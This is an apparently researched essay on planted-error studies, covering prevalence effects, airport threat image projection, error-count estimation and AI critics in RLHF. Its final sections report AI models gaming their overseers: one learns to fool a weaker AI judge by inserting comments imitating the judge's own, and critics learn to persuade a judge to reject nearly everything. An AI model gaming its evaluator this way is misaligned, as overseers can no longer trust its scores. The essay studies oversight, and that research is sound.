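The order can also change if planted errors are in different places from real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), which compares methods for deciding which software tests to run first, notes that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. A method that covers the whole program quickly could then look better on mutants than on real faults. Evenly spread planted errors could likewise give reviewers who skim everything an unfair advantage over those who concentrate where mistakes are most likely.

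Two tests can rank models similarly even when their scores differ. When Bourigault moved from artificial diagrams to more natural images, the share of valid descriptions fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the order of the models changed little, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.82 on two outside collections. If planted errors ranked reviewers about as consistently with real errors, they would be useful for choosing between reviewers, even if they overstated every reviewer's catch rate.

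## Does expecting errors change how people look for them?

In many planted-error studies, errors are far more common than in much ordinary work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of each participant's six tasks began with faulty code, and Tufano and colleagues planted an average of four flaws per program. Participants also know they are in a study. Someone who expects errors may search harder than usual, or object on weaker evidence. If so, the study's catch rate would not apply to that person's normal work.

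### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage and varied the prevalence of targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives their results:

| Prevalence | Targets missed |
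|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

These people had a catch rate of 93% at 50% prevalence but only 70% at 1%, so a test at 50% alone would have overstated their catch rate at the lower prevalence. Psychologists call this drop the prevalence effect.

Expectations also affect experts doing their real jobs. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. The study itself, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, reports that radiologists in that session, where half the cases had cancer, found cancers that had been missed in normal work, where about 1% did. The two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists were presumably more motivated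 in normal work, when they thought the patients were real, and that should have reduced misses there.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. A reviewer who often sees planted off-by-one errors could therefore become good at finding them and still miss a rare security flaw.

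### A higher threshold or a shorter search

People could miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they give up sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required before reporting one (the criterion, c) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, d′) did not change reliably. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

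With a d′ of 2, for example, raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers the catch rate from 84% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 7%. Studies with many planted errors may therefore overstate both rates.

This result doesn't rule out that people give up sooner. Someone who stops early finds fewer targets but also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, which can look like a higher criterion. The leading model of the effect includes both a threshold for identifying a target and one for quitting. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early quitting as the cause in searches of moving displays. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to lapses of attention instead, based on an experiment with 60 people. The cause of the well-established shift in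 criterion is still unsettled.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, the effect reverses. As one category becomes rarer, people start including items they would previously have left out. A code reviewer who rarely sees a serious bug might similarly start reporting nitpicks as bugs.

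It is uncertain how far these findings apply to text and code. The effect also occurs in tasks other than searching cluttered images. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 29% of targets when targets made up half of the trials and 13% when they were more common, and forensic trainees did not differ reliably from novices. But reviewing a program takes minutes of reasoning, and reviewers seldom learn straight away whether they missed something. It seems likely that expecting errors would still change how ready reviewers are to object. The habit of pressing the "absent" key too quickly, one proposed cause of the laboratory effect, seems much less relevant.

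One of the regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described something similar to the prevalence effect. This person checked a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors in normal work for decades. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a version for the US Federal Aviation Administration. If a screener missed an added image, the system stopped the conveyor belt and displayed a message about the miss.

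The main measure is the share of fictional items that a screener catches. At many European airports, screeners who catch less than a minimum share must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Airports also use the fictional items to keep screeners alert, as the SAGE air-defence network did with artificial radar signals. Airports typically add fictional items to 1–4% of bags, and real bombs and guns are far rarer, so the system changes the behaviour it measures.

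Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections of fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew that the system monitored them. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately revealed whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener had to check the bag again without it.

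About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the items were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% of them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person scored. By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 projections and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. The airport projected an item onto 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 3,450 bags to see 100 projections and 13,300 to see 386. Few code reviewers will do that many reviews for a study.

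Screeners' scores also predicted how well they did in about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted targets can identify the better screeners. It doesn't show that screeners catch the same share of real threats as fictional ones. The screeners tested had also been receiving projections and feedback throughout their normal work.

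Some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. The screeners found visible artefacts in 24% of them, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe or lying at an odd angle to neatly packed items. They rated the scenario as unrealistic in 26%, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, with a rate of 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to look for artefacts can score well without getting better at finding weapons, just as a code reviewer can learn to spot traces of the edit that planted an error.

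Adding targets doesn't necessarily make people better at telling threats from harmless items. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding artificial targets to simulated breast screening led people to catch more real ones, but in its second experiment false alarms nearly tripled and sensitivity did not improve. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planting known targets and then giving feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was the same kind as the one people later had to find.

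### After a visible failure

*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence on how expectations affect code review. Each participant saw all three conditions (correct code, a silent defect and a visible failure) once in each of two rounds. The order varied, so the researchers could check whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards.

| When the silent defect appeared | Participants who had this order | Defects fixed |
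|---|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after it | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

(These counts add up to 27 fixed defects, one fewer than the study's total.)

The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success undoes the effect. The difference between 50% and 9% was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after they adjusted for task difficulty. But if the extra care had merely worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, who fixed 1 of 11 defects. If they had fixed 3, the difference from 50% (12 of 24) could easily have been due to chance.

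The 39% is also an imperfect baseline. Participants kept the same order in both rounds, so half of those 36 tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

A larger change occurred between rounds. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions, so they learned whether they had missed the silent defect. The share of silent defects that they fixed rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). They went beyond the required tests no more often than before, about 92% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. But their checks were better, producing evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%. Participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%.

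One participant said that failing a task unexpectedly "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". This should worry researchers, because someone who expects a trap is no longer reviewing code in the usual way. However, every participant saw their results, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. A second group that completed both rounds without feedback would have made it possible to separate them.

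Knowing that it is only a study can also make people less careful. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need as much effort. The artificial setting could therefore raise or lower the catch rate.

### The same code with an AI label

People may also expect errors because of who or what they think wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Participants reviewed four short Python files, all based on code people had written before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted faults in the files and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

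The label made people look at the code for longer, mainly when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the difference was negligible on very short passages. The distance their eyes jumped between points stayed about the same. The researchers treat shorter jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that people spent more time without reading more thoroughly.

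That conclusion is tentative, because the study didn't measure how many bugs people found. Someone who rereads a passage could catch more bugs without changing the length of their eye movements. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between prompt and code, so part of the extra time may have come from having a specification to check the code against rather than from distrust of AI. Using a label without a prompt would separate the two effects.

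### Choosing the rate

A study meant to measure everyday performance should have the same error rate as everyday work. That rate isn't always low. People reviewing a model that fails half of a set of hard problems have something to find far more often than airport screeners do. The study's error rate includes natural errors as well as planted ones, so if 5% of programs already have a serious bug and a researcher plants one in 2% of the rest, about 7% of the programs will have one.

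Where errors are rare, most items have to be clean, which makes a study expensive. At 2% prevalence, 100 planted errors require 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 items. Here is the cost if each review takes 50 minutes, roughly what OpenAI's contractors needed:

| Share of items with a planted error | Items needed for 100 planted errors | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 167 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 833 hours |
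| 2% | 5,000 | 4,167 hours |

The last row represents about two years of full-time work for one person. Even then, a measured catch rate of 40% would have a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. Showing each planted error to several reviewers reduces the number of errors to write but not the reviewing time, because every reviewer still has to review the clean items.

The cheapest solution is to add planted errors to work people are already reviewing, as the mammography researchers did, because the organisation then pays only for the extra items. If that isn't possible, researchers can test the same errors at 50% and 10% prevalence to see whether the catch rate falls. With 100 errors at each prevalence, though, a drop in the catch rate from 40% to 30% could be due to chance.

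### What to tell reviewers

Reviewers who know the exact rate or the kinds of error can adjust their search to fit, but reviewers who are told nothing haven't agreed to be tested. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that some work over the coming months may contain deliberate errors, but not when or what kind. Airport screeners work under similar conditions, and their scores still predict how they do in covert tests. Khojah and colleagues invited people to a code review study without mentioning AI, which kept them from guessing the study's purpose.

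Researchers who want to measure ordinary performance should withhold feedback until the end of the study, because immediate feedback teaches reviewers how common errors are. Training reviewers does require feedback, but the resulting catch rate applies to reviewers who receive it.

After the study, researchers should tell participants which errors they planted, explain why they kept them secret, and correct any false beliefs they created. This matters most when the false information, such as a deliberately wrong diagnosis, could affect later decisions. If participants might talk to each other, researchers should wait until everyone has finished before giving the full explanation, and tell participants from the start that they will receive one.

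An airport can delete a fictional gun from an image, but a bug planted in a program works like any other bug and can do real damage if it is released. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted bugs, the other 60 could reach users. Researchers should therefore plant errors in separate copies that nobody can release, and restore the original after every review, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.

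If a rater misses a planted bug and gives the program a high score, that score must also be kept out of a reward model's training data. Permanently tagging every altered item and its ratings lets developers exclude them from training.

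## What does a catch rate say about errors nobody planted?

Researchers can use the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many natural errors remain, but only if reviewers are equally likely to catch both kinds. If reviewers caught half of the planted errors in a program, for example, they would also have caught about half of the natural ones, and about as many natural errors would remain as they had found. Software engineers turned this reasoning into a formula in the early 1970s. The assumption that both kinds are equally easy to catch is the formula's weak point, and it affects almost any conclusion about natural errors that rests on planted ones.

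### The seeding estimate

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills of IBM. Suppose researchers plant S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors. The catch rate is s/S. If reviewers found the same share of the natural errors, then

natural errors = n ÷ (s/S) = n × S / s

For example, if researchers plant 20 errors and reviewers find 10 of them plus 15 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 15 × 20 / 10 = 30, which leaves an estimated 15 unfound.

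Somebody has to confirm that the natural errors are real. If five of the 15 were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 20. Chance also matters in small studies. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding each planted error will find between 8 and 12 of the 20 about three times in four, and those two results give estimates of 37.5 and 25. If the reviewer finds no planted errors, the formula divides by zero. The 1977 report gives a version that avoids this:

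planted and natural errors together = (S + 1)(s + n + 1) / (s + 1) − 1

In the example, this comes to 48.6, or about 29 natural errors after subtracting the 20 planted ones.

Planting more errors reduces the effect of chance, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that reviewers are equally likely to find planted and natural errors. If they catch 50% of planted errors but only 25% of natural ones, the 15 natural errors they found came from a total of 60. That leaves 45 in the program, three times as many as the formula predicts.

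Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated this problem with programs that contained 400 natural errors, each half as likely as a planted error to turn up in any short period of testing. When testers had found half of the planted errors, an estimate that assumed both kinds were equally easy to find put the number of natural errors at 238 on average. The average rose to 304 when testers had found 90% of the planted errors, because by then they had also found most of the natural ones. At the halfway point, the estimate's 95% interval included the true number, 400, in only 2% of the simulations.

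The researchers also tried to estimate the ratio between the two rates from the same test results. When half of the planted errors were found, they got no estimate in about 44% of the simulations. They recommend getting the ratio from another source, or making the planted errors as similar as possible to natural ones.

Even a small difference between the catch rates for planted and natural errors matters when estimating how many errors remain. Mahmud's AI reviewers caught about 98.2% of planted bugs and 94.4% of natural ones in the same circuit designs. At those rates, they would find 944 of 1,000 natural bugs. Dividing 944 by the planted catch rate would put the total at about 961, which is only 4% too low. But that estimate would imply that 17 bugs remained, when the true number is 56.

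### Two reviewers instead of planted errors

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for errors without anyone having to plant them. Two reviewers check the same work independently. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and m errors are on both lists, then

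total errors = a × b / m

The reasoning is that the second reviewer should find the same share of all the errors as of those the first reviewer found. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 100 errors, and the reviewers find 20 and 25. They should have five in common, which gives an estimate of 100. With six in common, the estimate is 83, and with four it is 125.

Every error is natural, so realism isn't a concern. But the reviewers must miss errors independently, and people with similar training often don't. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors involve a library that neither reviewer knows, and each reviewer finds half of the other 60. They find 30 errors each and have about 15 in common, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which leaves out all 40 errors involving the library. If the reviewers search in different ways, for example if one reads the code and the other runs it, they may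 have fewer errors in common, which makes the estimate too high.

Running the same AI reviewer twice is an especially bad way to get a second opinion. Suppose a model finds 40 of 100 errors, and a second run finds 38 of the same errors and two new ones. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 38, or about 42, far below the actual 100. Using two people who start from the same critique would cause a similar problem.

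More elaborate versions of the method relax some of these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow bugs to differ in how easy they are to find, testers to differ in skill, or both. One widely studied version, the jackknife, allows for differences between bugs. If k reviewers find D different errors, and f of those are found by only one reviewer, the simplest jackknife estimate of the total number of errors is D + f(k − 1)/k. For example, if four reviewers find 30 different errors, 12 of which are found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 39.

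*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says usable capture-recapture estimates need at least four inspectors, which makes the method expensive. No version of the method can reliably count errors that none of the reviewers can find. Planted errors can reveal such a blind spot, as Litvak's deleted passages did, but only if somebody thinks to plant the kind of error the reviewers miss.

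### Reweighting by error type

If planted and natural errors differ mainly in how common each type is, researchers can correct for the difference. They calculate a catch rate for each type and weight it by that type's share of the natural errors. Suppose a study plants two types of error in equal numbers:

| Error type | Share of planted errors | Catch rate | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
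| Wrong value | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Missing requirement | 50% | 20% | 90% |

The catch rate on planted errors is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The expected rate on natural errors is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%.

The natural mix is hard to measure. Researchers can't get it by counting the natural errors of each type that reviewers report, because reviewers find some types more easily than others. If a program has 10 wrong values and 90 missing requirements, reviewers who catch 70% of the former and 20% of the latter will find 7 and 18. Wrong values then make up 28% of the errors found but only 10% of the errors present.

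Applying the seeding estimate to each type separately can correct this. It gives 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 wrong values and 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 missing requirements, a total of 100, whereas the overall catch rate of 45% would give only 56. But for types that reviewers seldom catch, a small change in the catch rate changes the estimate a lot. If the 20% comes from finding 4 of 20 planted errors, one more catch would lower the estimate for missing requirements from 90 to 72, and one fewer would raise it to 120.

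Reweighting also assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find. A contractor might leave out a requirement the user stated plainly, while a model might leave out one the user only implied, which may be harder to notice. If reviewers catch only 10% of the natural missing requirements, their overall catch rate is 16% instead of 25%. If nobody planted a particular type of error, the study has no catch rate for that type to reweight.

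### Which conclusions hold

The safest conclusion from a planted-error study is that reviewers miss at least a certain share of errors like the planted ones. If reviewers miss 60 of 100 planted errors, that refutes the claim that review catches nearly all such errors. If errors are rarer in everyday work, reviewers probably miss a larger share of them there.

An absolute catch rate for natural errors is much harder to establish. The study has to match the natural mix of errors and their difficulty within each type, and its reviewers have to behave as they normally would. For instance, the 27% catch rate of unassisted reviewers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment is not an estimate of the share of flaws people notice in ordinary model-written summaries.

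Defenders of planted-error studies often argue that comparisons between two conditions, such as reviewing with and without a critic, hold for natural errors even if the absolute catch rates don't, because both groups face the same errors. This is true if natural errors are harder for both groups to the same degree. For example, if two critics catch 60% and 50% of planted errors but catch natural errors half as often, their rates fall to 30% and 25% and the order stays the same.

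The defence fails when one critic has learned to find the kind of error that the researchers planted. Suppose critic A trained mostly on planted wrong values, while critic B had more general training:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values caught | 95% | 60% |
| Missing requirements caught | 25% | 40% |
| Planted errors caught (half of each type) | **60%** | 50% |
| Natural errors caught (10% wrong values) | 32% | **42%** |

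Critic A leads by 10 points on the planted errors but trails by 10 on the natural ones. It is the better choice only if wrong values make up more than 30% of natural errors. A comparison between assisted and unassisted people can reverse in the same way if critic A's comments lead people to stop looking for missing requirements.

This may happen in practice, since CriticGPT without its search method outperformed ChatGPT on planted bugs but not always on natural errors. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways to produce data for training models to critique mathematical solutions. Critics trained on bugs that a model had inserted were weaker than those trained on critiques written with a correct solution in view. The inserted bugs were repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic slips and confused variables.

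Comparing critics on each type of error can rule out many reversals in their ranking, because a critic that is better on every type stays ahead in any mix of those types. Researchers should therefore report comparisons by type, and be cautious when the ranking changes from one type to another.

### From catch rates to better models

Even a perfect catch rate for natural errors would not show whether help from critics produces better models. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would run RLHF twice, once with critics helping the raters and once without, and compare the resulting models. Because this was too expensive, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also said that it might not, because critics could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

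Suppose, for example, that half of a model's flawed answers contain a wrong value and half leave out a requirement. Without a critic, raters catch 60% of each type. With a critic, they catch all the wrong values but only 40% of the missing requirements, which raises their overall catch rate from 60% to 70%. Suppose also that raters give a flawed answer 10 points if they miss the flaw, because the answer looks impressive, and 0 if they catch it. They give a plain, correct answer 5 points.

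Without the critic, flawed answers average 4 points, so training favours correct ones. With the critic, raters catch more errors overall but miss omitted requirements. Answers that leave out a requirement then average 6 points, so training favours them over correct answers and the model learns to make that error.

Research on reward models supports the general point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model of training, that a wrong score has almost no effect if the language model is very unlikely to write the answer in question. A score that is too low can even help if it steers the language model away from mediocre answers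 it would otherwise get stuck on. The harm from a missed error therefore depends on how often the language model writes such answers and how well they score compared with its others, but a catch rate counts every miss equally.

In June 2024, OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF process. But nobody appears to have published the comparison McAleese and colleagues described, with human raters and two trained models, though several studies have tested parts of it.

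*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label answers as right or wrong. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, where the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less on its own once it had the critic's comments. The researchers did not train any models on these labels, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better model.

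In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used arguments from a strong model to help train a weak one, then trained the strong model on the weak one's labels. This improved the strong model's results on standard language tests. The weak model took the place of human raters.

*EnGRICH* (2026) trained a reward model partly on critiques written by people. A small language model trained with that reward model scored 87.1% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.7% when the reward model had learned only from people's preferences. This suggests that written criticism contains useful information for training, but not that AI critics help raters provide that information.

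In the closest test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge that did not have the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique written by the same model. The less the judge believed the solution, the more reward the model earned for its critique.

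| Training rewards | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The larger benefit came later in training. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's own. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

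In early trials with no length limit, however, the critic learned to write long critiques that persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the models also learned to exploit the judge.

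Kenton and colleagues' success also depended on training the critic and the solver together. In preliminary trials, critics that stayed fixed during training were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. A company that gives its raters a finished critic like CriticGPT is closer to that unsuccessful setup, though human raters might use a fixed critic better than a weak AI judge did.
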